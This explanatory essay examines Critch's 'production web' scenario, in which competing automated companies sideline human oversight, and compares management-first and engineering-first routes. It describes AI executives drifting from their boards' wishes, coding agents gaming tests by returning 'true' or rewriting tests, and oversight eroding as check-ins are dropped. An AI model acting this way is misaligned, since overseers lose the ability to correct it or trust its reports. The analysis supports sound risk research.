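# Management-first and engineering-first routes into an AI production web

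## The production web story and its two versions

A production web is a hypothetical group of automated companies that supply one another and can run without human input. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the idea on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay for people who study whether AI could cause human extinction. In his story, companies adopt AI because it makes them more profitable. They come to trade mostly with one another and eventually use up things that people need to stay alive, without anyone planning this or any single machine seizing power.

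Critch told the story in several versions. The first two end the same way but differ in whether AI takes over management before engineering (the management-first route) or software engineering before management (the engineering-first route).

Critch had worked as an algorithmic stock trader and as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. Most research on extinction risk at the time concerned one powerful AI system with the wrong goals. Researchers call a scenario with a single dominant power "unipolar" and one with many powerful actors "multipolar". Critch thought multipolar scenarios had received too little technical attention.

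### The restaurant walk

Critch calls what drives the story a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), meaning a process that reaches the same result whichever people, firms or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and that walker hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the roles of leader and follower persist while different people fill them. Whoever is in front at the time chooses the path, and the others follow.

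He adds that even if you only want to keep one person away from the restaurant, persuading the whole group not to go can be easier than persuading that person alone. He suspects the same holds for AI. Fixing or shutting down one AI system or company may not stop a harmful process, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies operate.

A shared plan keeps the walkers on course, and competition has the same effect in the production web. A company that keeps slow human steps in its business loses customers to one that has removed those steps, so it either automates too or shrinks. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, meaning feedback that corrects departures from a course, and warns against thinking of it as an agent with its own wishes. He doesn't think all such processes are bad. For instance, he endorses a proposal for competing private regulators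 of AI because competition among them might help regulation keep up with the technology.

One explanation of the catastrophe is that many agents each played a part and none was mainly to blame. Another is that competition to produce gradually removed humans from control and then drove them extinct. Critch regards these explanations as compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but they suggest different remedies. The first points to building AI systems that strongly prefer not to sideline or kill people, and the second to reducing the competitive pressure itself.

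Much of the story depends on that pressure being strong. One reviewer, who admired the essay, objected that Critch assumes much of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel. The reviewer expected that more detailed scenarios could address most of this, but the essay does not include them, so it remains unclear how quickly competition would force anyone to change.

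### The plot that both versions share

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into an assistant for one kind of office work, and its users discover that it can do almost their entire job. The assistant spreads through nearly every industry, and companies that hold back from using it begin to fall behind.

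As companies come closer to full automation, they respond faster, can handle more deals and negotiate more inventively. Over time, mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small trading economy with a new kind of "precision manufacturing" company, whose robots can build almost anything. With materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers, such a manufacturer can make what the other companies need to keep going.

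At this point the companies can get everything they need from one another, though people still work inside them. Then one of the companies develops a second assistant for the kind of work the first did not cover, and within a few years software and robots replace the human workers at most of the companies. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

Loosely speaking, each company now maximises production in its sector. Its actual objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters. Training during the early boom in assistant software shaped these parameters to yield productive business practices. For a while this seems good, since people can buy a great many goods at very low prices.

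Audits fail next. The companies find banks with human staff too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators who want to know how the companies produce so much so cheaply find no paper trail. American courts are little help because antitrust law relies on the consumer welfare standard, which judges a company's conduct by its effect on consumers, and consumers are doing very well. Even the companies' own board members, "concerned and overwhelmed", cannot tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it.

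By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for their basic needs, and the facilities are everywhere and well defended. The companies no longer have to please anyone. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which machines can do without, dwindle until humans cannot survive.

### What changes when engineering comes first

Critch wrote the engineering-first version as an edit of the management-first one, with the changed words marked, so the differences are easy to list.

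| | Management first (v.1a) | Engineering first (v.1b) |
|---|---|---|
| First tool | A management assistant that studies a company's cash flows, workflows, communications and personal relations and recommends more profitable decisions | A coding assistant that writes software from engineers' plain-language instructions |
| Whose job goes first | Managers, who let the software direct their staff | Engineers, who let the software run their projects |
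| How high the first wave reaches | Sometimes the chief executive (CEO) | Sometimes the chief technology officer (CTO) |
| Where negotiation software comes from | No separate step | Companies build it with the coding assistant to improve their flow of deals |
| Second tool | An engineer-assistant, which can also upgrade the management assistant | A manager-assistant, which decides what to build next and instructs the coding assistants |

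The negotiation row matters because a production web forms through trade, so something must first be able to strike deals at machine speed. A management assistant plausibly does this as part of its job, but a coding assistant does not, so Critch has to add a step in which companies use it to build negotiating software. In the engineering-first version, machines therefore take over part of the commercial side of management well before the manager-assistant exists, so that version is not purely engineering-first.

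In both versions the second tool arrives only after the web has taken shape, so the two differ a great deal in the middle of the story. In the management-first version, software runs companies whose engineers are still human, while in the engineering-first version, software builds nearly everything but humans still decide what to build. For the rest of the engineering-first version, Critch refers the reader back to the management-first text. In that text, the companies' objectives came out of the boom in management assistants. The engineering-first version starts without such a boom, so it is unclear where its companies get their objectives.

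Critch wrote both versions to make the process behind them visible. A reader of only the management-first story tends to focus on the management software and think of remedies aimed at it. The second version rearranges the roles but ends the same way, which makes it easier to see that competitive pressure is common to both. Critch holds that this pressure is the same whichever kind of job is automated first, as long as both eventually are.

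Critch varied other parts of the story in the same way. In v.1c, some banks automate themselves and so keep the companies as customers, and regulators demand detailed reports on spending. But countries with looser rules boom, and the stricter ones relax their own rules or fall behind. In v.1d, events move faster, and by day 150 trading programs that run autonomously on a new digital currency have business arrangements with almost every major company. All of these versions illustrate the claim but don't test it, because Critch chose the endings.

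### How later retellings chose an order

*TASRA* (2023), by Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies. It keeps only the management-first order of the story, numbered 1b, which is different from Critch's engineering-first v.1b. It places the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", where no single group is accountable for the technology, alongside a real example, the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes.

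The revised story also introduces the engineer-assistant early, before the web forms, which removes most of the middle period in which software manages and humans engineer. The companies now pursue a blend of profitability, size, market share and social status instead of maximising production. Their software learned this objective by imitating human business leaders. The new objective is easier to believe, because hardly any owner wants production for its own sake, whereas software trained to copy successful executives could well adopt their goals.

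The ending is also less final. People have to decide when and how to shut the companies down by force. In the best case, the shutdown is followed by decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. In the worst case, humanity fights a war with the companies or dies out before it can organise a defence.

Critch and Russell summarize the logic of their story without mentioning managers or engineers. In their summary, institutions hand control to AI because automation speeds up their internal work and because it lets them close deals sooner with partners that have also automated. Either reason would apply to any department.

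By October 2024, Critch was concerned with the order in which industries are automated rather than the order within companies. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* he describes "industrial dehumanization", the gradual handover of whole industries to machines after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do human work across the board), and puts the probability of extinction by this path at about 50 per cent. Competition still matters, but the driving force is now the 1 to 10 per cent of people who he expects will knowingly accept AI as humanity's successor and gain power as the economy moves that way. He wants to strengthen industries that serve only humans, such as healthcare and farming, before the others leave them behind.

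*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, describes a third order, in which companies improve one department at a time without ever planning to automate fully. In a supply-chain company, algorithms first suggest prices and handle procurement, then scheduling systems manage production, and logistics and customer service follow. Management comes late, when managers can no longer keep up with the volume of decisions. The purchasing system makes a decision every few seconds and has placed hundreds of orders while the managers are still reviewing the first batch. They cannot slow it down because competitors with similar systems react to the market in real time, so the company automates the managers too.

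The same retelling explains how automated companies find each other. A steel maker's purchasing software requests iron ore quotes from hundreds of suppliers. Suppliers with human sales teams need hours or days to respond, while a few automated ones respond in seconds. Within months, the steel maker buys only from the automated suppliers.

This sequence matches neither the management-first nor the engineering-first version, because it has no separate step for software engineering. Machines replace managers late, as in the engineering-first version, but they start by taking over ordinary business decisions. Grey and Segerie also add a legal requirement, absent from the earlier versions, that AI systems write out their reasoning. People can read this reasoning, but they can no longer understand all the data on which it rests.

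### Oversight and authority

Being able to read a decision is different from being in control of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that someone has oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-generated work for errors. The paper is about using AI to develop AI, but the definition fits a purchasing department equally well.

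They call the amount of oversight that a process needs its oversight demand. The quantity that matters in the end is the shortfall:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Oversight capacity is a separate quantity that covers the expertise, working hours and monitoring tools available for oversight, whether or not anyone uses them. A company may have plenty of capacity and leave it idle to save money or out of negligence.

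A gap can open in more than one way. Grey and Segerie's purchasing managers run out of capacity because the number of orders grows but their working day doesn't. A chief executive in the same story insists on human approval for major decisions, and she has people who could do the checking. But her rivals close deals in minutes while her company takes hours, and her shareholders revolt. If she gives in, the gap opens even though she still has people to check the decisions.

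Automation can also narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that researchers freed from routine coding could use the time for oversight. But they could also use it to make AI more capable, which would raise the demand for oversight. Because people disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile, Chan and colleagues focus on changes in demand rather than its absolute level.

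Who has the right to decide is a separate question. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this right formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Different people often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

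Their model shows why a sensible superior would rubber-stamp anything. A board and an executive have to choose among several projects. With probability *E* the board finds out what each project is worth and picks its own favourite, which pays it *B*. Otherwise it knows nothing. The executive finds out with probability *e*, and if the board is in the dark he proposes his own favourite. The board accepts, because at least one of the projects is ruinous and picking blindly would be worse than trusting him. On average his favourite pays the board α*B*, where α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how well his interests match the board's. The board's expected payoff is

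*u* = *E B* + (1 − *E*) *e* α *B* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of becoming informed. The executive has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the board could overrule him whenever it liked. Aghion and Tirole name several things that shift real authority downwards, among them overload, when a superior has too many matters to look into, and urgency, when there is no time for a proper investigation. An automated company would have plenty of both.

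Suppose that software takes the executive's place and is always informed, so that *e* = 1, while the board informs itself about one decision in ten. The software then has real authority over the other nine. If α is 0.95, the board still receives 95.5 per cent of the best possible payoff, before subtracting the cost of informing itself, so it is reasonable for the board to sign whatever the software proposes. But the board members in Critch's story, unlike the board in the model, do not know α, and to find out they would need the information they have stopped gathering.

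## Management first: how a board loses control of an automated company

Directors depend on other people for most of what they know about their company. They meet a few times a year and get reports from the chief executive, who relies on several layers of managers. On the management-first route, software gradually takes over this chain while the engineers and most other staff are still human.

### From advice to command

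*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gets from the first management assistant to automated chief executives in two paragraphs. In more detail, the handover has about five steps:

| What the software does | Who decides | Who knows what is going on | What would reveal an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends decisions | The manager | The manager and the staff | The manager's judgement, before anyone acts |
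| Makes recommendations that managers accept by default | The manager on paper, the software in practice | The staff, and any manager who bothers to ask | A bad result, such as a lost customer |
| Directs staff itself | The software, within limits that a manager sets | The staff, each for their own part | A worker who questions an instruction |
| Replaces layers of management | The software, under a human chief executive | The staff, while the chief executive reads the software's reports | A worker who gets through to the chief executive, or an audit |
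| Acts as chief executive | The software, under a board that can dismiss it | The staff, but no person sees the whole | A meeting with the board, or an audit |

Accepting recommendations by default is easy to overlook because nothing on the organisation chart changes. A manager who finds that the software is right nearly every time has little reason to study each suggestion, just as the board in Aghion and Tirole's model had little reason to second-guess its executive. In Critch and Russell's version, managers might also follow the software gladly even where shareholders gain little, because it favours decisions that bring managers good publicity and networking opportunities as well as profits.

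Once the software gives staff their instructions and settles their quarrels, the manager hears much less from them. That makes the manager easy to cut, but the company also loses a check. When the same system produces the sales figures and acts on them, the figures no longer pass through several people, any of whom might have noticed a problem.

*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar handover. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032, but they are mostly gimmicks that perform poorly, and their human boards do something like a manager's job. A few years later, many companies have a human board, some human employees and practically no human managers. In 2041 all but two small countries still require directors to be human, and several require the same of company officers, but these people increasingly let AI do much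 or all of their work. Such laws protect little more than their formal authority. The automated firms nevertheless cause less of the kind of harm that leads to lawsuits than the human-run firms they replaced, and the story is not one of doom.

One reader of that story pointed out that management consists of many tasks, which software is unlikely to master all at once. Allocating work is easier to automate than setting strategy, and a small company that can't afford a project manager may settle for a mediocre automated one. The five steps could therefore overlap, with software directing staff in one department while only giving advice in another. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that a start-up called Skyfall AI plans to buy a company and give an AI real authority to run it, so the last step may be near in at least one case.

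### Why automated managers might win

Competition forces companies down this path only if automated management outperforms human management. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives several reasons why it might. He imagines companies staffed entirely by AI that can do basically anything a person can, and he is only 25 per cent sure that this picture is roughly right.

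His first reason is that companies can copy software. The head of Google cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, review every change to its code and conduct every negotiation. The copies could also pass what they learn to a central system, which would receive information directly from every customer conversation and engineering decision instead of through the filtered reports and dashboards that a human chief executive sees.

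An automated company can also improve its decisions by spending more on computing power. Patel thinks it could make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year this way, so that its automated chief executive could simulate how regulators would react to a takeover or compare a thousand strategies. A successful automated company could also copy itself, which today's companies cannot do because they consist of people, so the best-run companies would multiply.

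If AI managers were this capable, human managers could hardly compete with them. Patel's argument applies much less to the years before that, when the software is good at some parts of the job and poor at others. A company might then do best with a mixture of people and software, in which case competition would not push it to replace all its human managers.

The features that make Patel's companies efficient also make them hard to supervise. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts for another person has different aims or knows more. Patel expects this problem to vanish inside the company, where every manager is a copy of the same system. But in a footnote he says it will get worse between the AI that runs the company and the outside shareholders, who know "roughly nothing". The board is in the same position as the shareholders. Human managers sometimes disagree with each other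 or complain to a director, but copies of one system would have less to disagree about. They would also share its blind spots, so a mistake that one human manager in a thousand might make could occur in every department at once.

Patel does keep one outside check, the market. A company whose planning no longer matches reality will lose money, and he thinks such losses will keep correcting even very large automated firms. He may be right, but profits only show whether customers are buying. The companies in Critch's story pass this test easily because their goods are cheap and plentiful.

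### How check-ins disappear

When software is the chief executive, the directors' main chance to correct it is a regular meeting that Critch calls an "alignment check-in". The directors give it feedback, which keeps its later decisions closer to their wishes. Critch described these meetings in the comments under his essay, in an exchange with Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

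The directors eventually notice that these meetings slow the company down, and they tell the AI chief executive to act without consulting them more and more often. It may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less well. They tell it to go ahead anyway because rivals that skip their own check-ins are moving faster, though every board wishes the others would stop skipping them.

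Competition can lead boards to an outcome that none of them likes, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies compete, and each board either keeps its check-ins or drops them. If both keep them, each board values the result at 3. If only one drops them, its company takes business from the other, so that board gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both drop them, neither company takes business from the other and both boards have less control, so each gets 2. Each board does better by dropping its check-ins, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). Both therefore drop them and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

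The numbers are made up, and the result depends on them. If skipping check-ins made a company only a little faster, or if directors cared more about control, keeping the check-ins would be the better choice even against a rival that had dropped them. Critch gives no estimate of how much speed a company would gain.

He thinks the solution is for companies to agree to keep humans in control. He mentions antitrust law as one obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors. Boards would also find it hard to tell whether their rivals' meetings were serious or only for show. One commenter suggested that aligned AI systems could work out how to cooperate by themselves. Critch and Christiano both replied, in effect, that a system can be well aligned with its owner and still fail to reach a deal with others. A handful of giant companies could reach an agreement more easily than thousands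 of small ones, and Patel expects automated firms to grow much larger than today's because communication inside them is so easy.

### Would the chief executive warn its board?

Christiano found it hard to see why things would go this far. He asked why an aligned chief executive would not simply explain the danger to its board. The directors and their shareholders stand to lose everything, so a system that served them would seek their help. He also pointed out that an aligned company could automate fully, trade in the same network and produce as efficiently as the others, and still hand the proceeds to its shareholders.

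Critch replied that by this point the board has already told the chief executive to move so fast that such conversations rarely happen.

This explains why regular meetings stop, but it doesn't really explain why the chief executive never calls a special one, since one urgent message would be almost no burden on the company. The chief executive would stay silent only if it also missed the danger, perhaps because no single company's decisions look harmful. Alternatively, it might speak up and find that the directors feel unable to act alone. Critch's account suggests the second possibility, because his chief executive gives a warning and the board overrules it.

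Carl Shulman, another participant, thought that AI advisers honest enough not to hide a coming extermination would also warn the leaders of the major powers. He thought these leaders were few enough to strike a bargain and had the power to enforce it. Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would each keep loosening control over their technology until humanity died out.

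Christiano also asked why anyone should call such a chief executive aligned. He regards it as a standard case of misalignment when a system keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants, or does good things only when someone can check. He thinks that alignment research exists to prevent this, and that a company with no progress on alignment would have the same problem.

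Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. The chief executive in his scenario is highly but not perfectly aligned, and becomes slightly less so each time the board agrees to fewer check-ins. Critch accepted the word "misaligned" for the result, though he would have said "imperfectly aligned".

They disagreed partly about a word, but also about what to work on. Christiano wanted more research on making individual systems do what their owners want. Critch expected technology companies to put great effort into that anyway, and thought an extra researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries can bargain. A reader suggested that the two pictured check-ins differently. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and a board that drops the check-ins to save time is giving up something that takes little effort.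 If correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the system was badly misaligned all along. The reader guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to get harder as AI improves, whereas Critch expected them to stay easy but become too slow to compete.

Christiano also doubted that competition puts those who act on human values at much of a disadvantage. He estimated that someone who saves 95 per cent of their income while the average is 99 per cent would still have about half their original share of the world after the economy had grown 10,000-fold. So a company could spend a good deal on people without falling far behind. This argument is strong on what happens to a company's earnings but weaker on the loss of check-ins, because check-ins take time rather than money. A supplier that takes two days to consult its board may lose the whole order to one that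 answers in seconds, as in Grey and Segerie's story about the steel maker.

### Ten thousand decisions between check-ins

Critch used arithmetic to explain why he insists on degrees. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically 0. Suppose each decision has a 0.9999 chance of matching the board's wishes, independently of the others. Then the chance that *n* decisions in a row all match is 0.9999ⁿ.

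| Decisions between check-ins | Chance that none departs from the board's wishes | Average number of departures | Average number of decisions between a departure and the next check-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.01 | about 50 |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 0.1 | about 500 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 1 | about 5,000 |

Meeting more often does not by itself prevent departures. There is an average of one departure in 10,000 decisions, whether the board meets once or a hundred times over that period. More frequent meetings reduce how long a departure goes unnoticed and how much the company builds on it. The board can reverse a bad price at the next meeting, but it may not be able to buy back a factory or rehire a team that has found other jobs.

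The directors also have to find the departure. If there are 100 decisions, they can perhaps read them all. If there are 10,000 and they read 100 at random, they have a 1 per cent chance of finding the one that went wrong. They would do better to look at the largest decisions or the strangest results, but then they depend on the chief executive's records to identify those.

Fewer check-ins could also lower the 0.9999, since the feedback was helping to keep it high. If it fell to 0.999, the average number of departures in 10,000 decisions would rise from one to ten, and the chance of having none would drop to about 1 in 22,000.

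Real errors may not be independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula and show where it fails. They had language models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the more mistakes the models made later. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this, which is encouraging because the best current systems all work that way.

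Researchers do not yet know whether the error rate changes over a long job. Ord found that a constant rate fitted AI agents' results on software and research tasks fairly well (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, 2025). He has since concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on, according to Zhao (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026). Zhao shows that the data cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. When he compared repeated runs of the same tasks, he found evidence against a constant or falling rate for five leading models, but this finding depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

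Frequent checks look most useful if early mistakes spoil the work that follows. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested older models such as GPT-4o-mini and found that the first error tended to come about a third of the way through a task and that the models rarely recovered. Newer models may well do better.

All these experiments used tasks with a right answer, and a board's wishes are rarely so clear. Suppose the chief executive gives slightly too little weight to the safety of the staff. Each decision would pass a check, but thousands of them push the company in the same direction. The formula misses this drift because it classifies each decision as right or wrong. To catch it, directors have to compare the company with what it was a year ago, which takes more discussion than approving a list of decisions.

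### What the staff can still stop

On this route, the chief executive still needs people to carry out many of its decisions. It may be able to redesign a product in a minute, but human engineers need weeks to build the new version, which gives the directors some time to object. Staff also see things that aren't in board papers. An engineer may wonder why the new design leaves out a safety cut-off, or a warehouse worker may notice that the company is storing far more chemicals than it could use. They can ask questions, refuse to do the work, or go to a director, a regulator or a newspaper.

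This is a real safeguard, but each worker sees only a small part of the company. Dividing work this way is normal and efficient, so staff can miss the company's overall direction even if the chief executive hides nothing. For example, an engineer who improves one pump has no way of knowing that the company is about to drain a river.

The safeguard gets weaker when the software also hires, rates and dismisses staff. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small, early case at a shop in San Francisco. Such software can push out employees who question instructions even if no one intends it to. If it rates people by how quickly they finish their tasks, those who stop to question an instruction will score lower than those who don't. If one in five of these questioners loses their job each year and the software hires no new ones, only about a third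 will be left after five years, and they will have learned that asking questions lowers their ratings.

A board could slow this down by making some appointments itself. It might, for example, employ a few engineers and accountants who report directly to it and whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. Unions and whistleblower protection laws would also help. But these measures take time and money, so boards would feel the same pressure to drop them as they felt to drop the check-ins.

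Slow human engineers also give companies a reason to look for something faster. When the engineer-assistant arrives, the chief executive can carry out its own decisions without those engineers, and the directors lose the people inside the company who could have warned them that something was wrong.

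## Engineering first: how managers stop understanding what their company builds

On the engineering-first route, software takes over the engineers' work first. Human managers still choose the products, sign the contracts and can stop any project. But most of what they know about how those products work comes from engineers, so the company loses its engineers' warnings early.

### From writing code to choosing what to build

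At a hypothetical cement company, the head of logistics wants a program to schedule deliveries. At first, an engineer describes the program in plain English and a coding assistant writes it. She reads the code and notices that the program postpones lorry maintenance on busy days. She tells the head of logistics, who forbids it. He approves the program's purpose, budget and release. He can't read code, but he can understand any choice that matters by asking someone who can read it.

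Next, the software runs the whole project. It divides the work, writes the parts and fixes faults, while the engineer looks after several projects at once and mostly reads summaries. The manager approves the same things as before and still knows what the program is for and roughly how it works. But the maintenance rule is now a few lines among thousands, and perhaps nobody has noticed it.

Some teams already work this way. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a group at OpenAI that started with three engineers and built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. AI agents produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 sets of changes. The agents often worked on a single task for more than six hours, sometimes while the engineers slept. The engineers decided what to work on, turned user feedback into success criteria and checked the results.

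The software then starts to check its own work. Critch's story leaves this step out but needs it, because engineers who had to check every change would soon hold the company up. In Lopopolo's group, people may review changes but don't have to, and agents do nearly all the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found agents reviewing each other's work in public software projects too. At the cement company, one copy of the assistant now writes the scheduling program, another writes the tests and a third reviews the code. The tests measure whether deliveries arrive on time, which they do, partly because the lorries miss maintenance. When a release passes every test, the manager approves it, knowing that deliveries are on time but not that maintenance is being missed.

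Once software is cheap to build, the company has the assistant build a program that negotiates with customers and suppliers. Managers set the limits, such as the lowest price and the largest contract. They could also approve each deal, though the company would then lose much of the speed it wanted. They can understand any single deal by reading it, but judging whether the deals are good is harder.

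Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) illustrates this on a small scale. For a week, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them, and the agents closed 186 deals without asking anyone's approval. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and those with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. A company would keep better accounts than a person selling their belongings, but it too would see only the deals its software made, not the better ones it missed.

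The cement company's negotiating program promises customers fast delivery because the scheduling program reports that this is possible. The company's contracts now depend on the skipped maintenance.

By this time the managers are the slow part of the company. Suppose a project used to take ten weeks, two for managers to decide what to build and eight for engineers to build it. If software now does the building ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks, and the managers' decisions take up 71 per cent of that time. A company that wants to go even faster has to speed up those decisions.

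The manager-assistant decides what the company needs next and instructs the coding assistants. At the cement company, it finds that deliveries are nearly always on time and proposes doubling the delivery business. The managers approve a yearly plan and a budget. They can understand the aims and the forecasts, but these depend on programs that nobody in the company has read. Instructions now go from one piece of software to another, so no one has to put them in terms a manager could follow.

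### Approval without understanding

The managers have kept their formal authority at every step. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between hard and soft information helps explain how they lose real authority. A superior can verify hard information immediately and without effort but cannot verify soft information, so a subordinate who passes on soft information is only making a suggestion.

A test result looks like hard information because the manager can see that the program passed and can have the test run again. But whether the test covers what he cares about is soft information, since he would need to understand the program to find out. The same is true of the summary and the dashboard. In Lopopolo's project, agents write the product as well as the tests, the documentation and the files that define the dashboards. A manager who relies on these may think he is checking the agents' work when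 he is accepting their suggestion.

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how tests failed at StrongDM, a security software company whose AI team forbids people to write or review code. Early on, the team's agents passed narrow tests by writing code that just returned "true". McCarthy warns that agents can also rewrite a test to match the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios describing what a user would do, often stored them outside the codebase, and measured what fraction of trial runs would probably satisfy the user. It also built replicas of services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour.

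These are much better tests, but AI still judges the results. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that a builder and an inspector of the same kind may share blind spots. Human testers are useful largely because they make different assumptions from the person who wrote the code.

Suppose, for illustration, that a coding agent makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of its changes and a reviewer misses one mistake in ten. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss every kind of mistake, one bad change in 1,000 gets through. A second reviewer reduces this to one in 10,000. Now suppose that the reviewers are copies of the agent, and that half the mistakes are of a kind that no copy can detect. If reviewers still miss one in ten of the rest, one reviewer lets through 5.5 bad changes in 1,000. Two let through about 5, but the dashboard shows the same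 two approvals as in the first case.

Lopopolo's engineers could have checked everything instead, but they would have had no time for anything else, including directing the agents. Each engineer handled an average of 3.5 sets of changes a day, with roughly 670 lines of new code per set. In an eight-hour day, that would leave about 2.3 hours to review each set. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This is sensible for an internal product whose users report its faults, but less so for a program that decides when to service a lorry's brakes.

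Managers are also in a weaker position when they get involved late. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior who waits for a subordinate's report before looking into a matter may have to accept the report for lack of time. Their example is an outside examiner who first gets involved when the thesis is finished. Managers who first look at a project when it is ready for release have the same problem. They can refuse to approve it, but they would have to explain the delay without being able to name anything wrong with the project.

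### Why supervisors lose their skills

The company could keep some engineers to watch the software and step in when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this arrangement often disappoints. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to do the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over in an emergency.

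Taking over from a computer requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few adjustments. One who has spent years watching a computer do this may overshoot, correct too far and be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged. Something has usually gone wrong by the time he takes over, so he needs to be better than average. His knowledge of the plant has faded too, because people remember best what they use often.

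The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An engineer who has to repair a program she has never read would need far longer to understand it.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep monitoring for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. An attentive operator still has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than he does. He has no good way of telling which of its decisions are wrong, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

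Automation can hide a fault by making up for it. At the cement company, when a lorry breaks down, the scheduling program sends another. Deliveries stay on time and the dashboard stays green until too few working lorries are left.

A company may not notice the loss of skill for years because its first supervisors learned the work by doing it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to AI agents and warns that newcomers who rely on them may never learn enough to supervise them. People may also get used to approving what agents produce. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved more agent-written code as they gained experience with it, and *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that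 reviewers devoted a smaller share of their comments on such code to understanding it.

A chemical plant operator may have only seconds to react, but a company can usually delay a software release until someone has read the code, and can often restore the previous version if the release fails. Bainbridge's points about time pressure therefore apply better to the negotiating program, which may commit the company to a contract before anyone has reviewed it, though her points about skill apply to both.

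Most managers never had these skills, but they lose the ability to ask someone who does. If the head of logistics wants to know why maintenance costs have fallen and the engineer has to ask the coding assistant, the answer comes from the same software that did the work.

### When AI companies automate their own research

The cement company uses a coding assistant but does nothing to improve it. An AI company can use its assistant to build a better one, which then helps build the next. These two forms of the engineering-first route speed up different parts of it, though Critch's story does not distinguish between them.

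*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. By then, AI companies were using their newest models for research before releasing them. One employee had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

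The report arranges the work of AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. Strategy and leadership are management, so an AI company that automates all of its research ends up with something like Critch's manager-assistant, at least for its own field.

The participants disagreed about how much of the research AI would take over. Some expected each improvement to speed up the next until human involvement in the research, and human understanding of it, fell towards zero. Others expected people to stay closely involved, either because some tasks resist automation or because progress keeps creating new tasks that only people can do. A third possibility is that AI does most of the research but progress still levels off because each advance takes more effort than the last.

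The ten-week project shows how a task that resists automation limits progress. Even if software built everything instantly, the managers would still take two weeks to decide, so the company could work at most five times as fast as before. But this limit disappears if AI learns to make the decisions too. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the dispute in advance, since one side can call any remaining bottleneck temporary and the other can say any progress is limited to the easy tasks.

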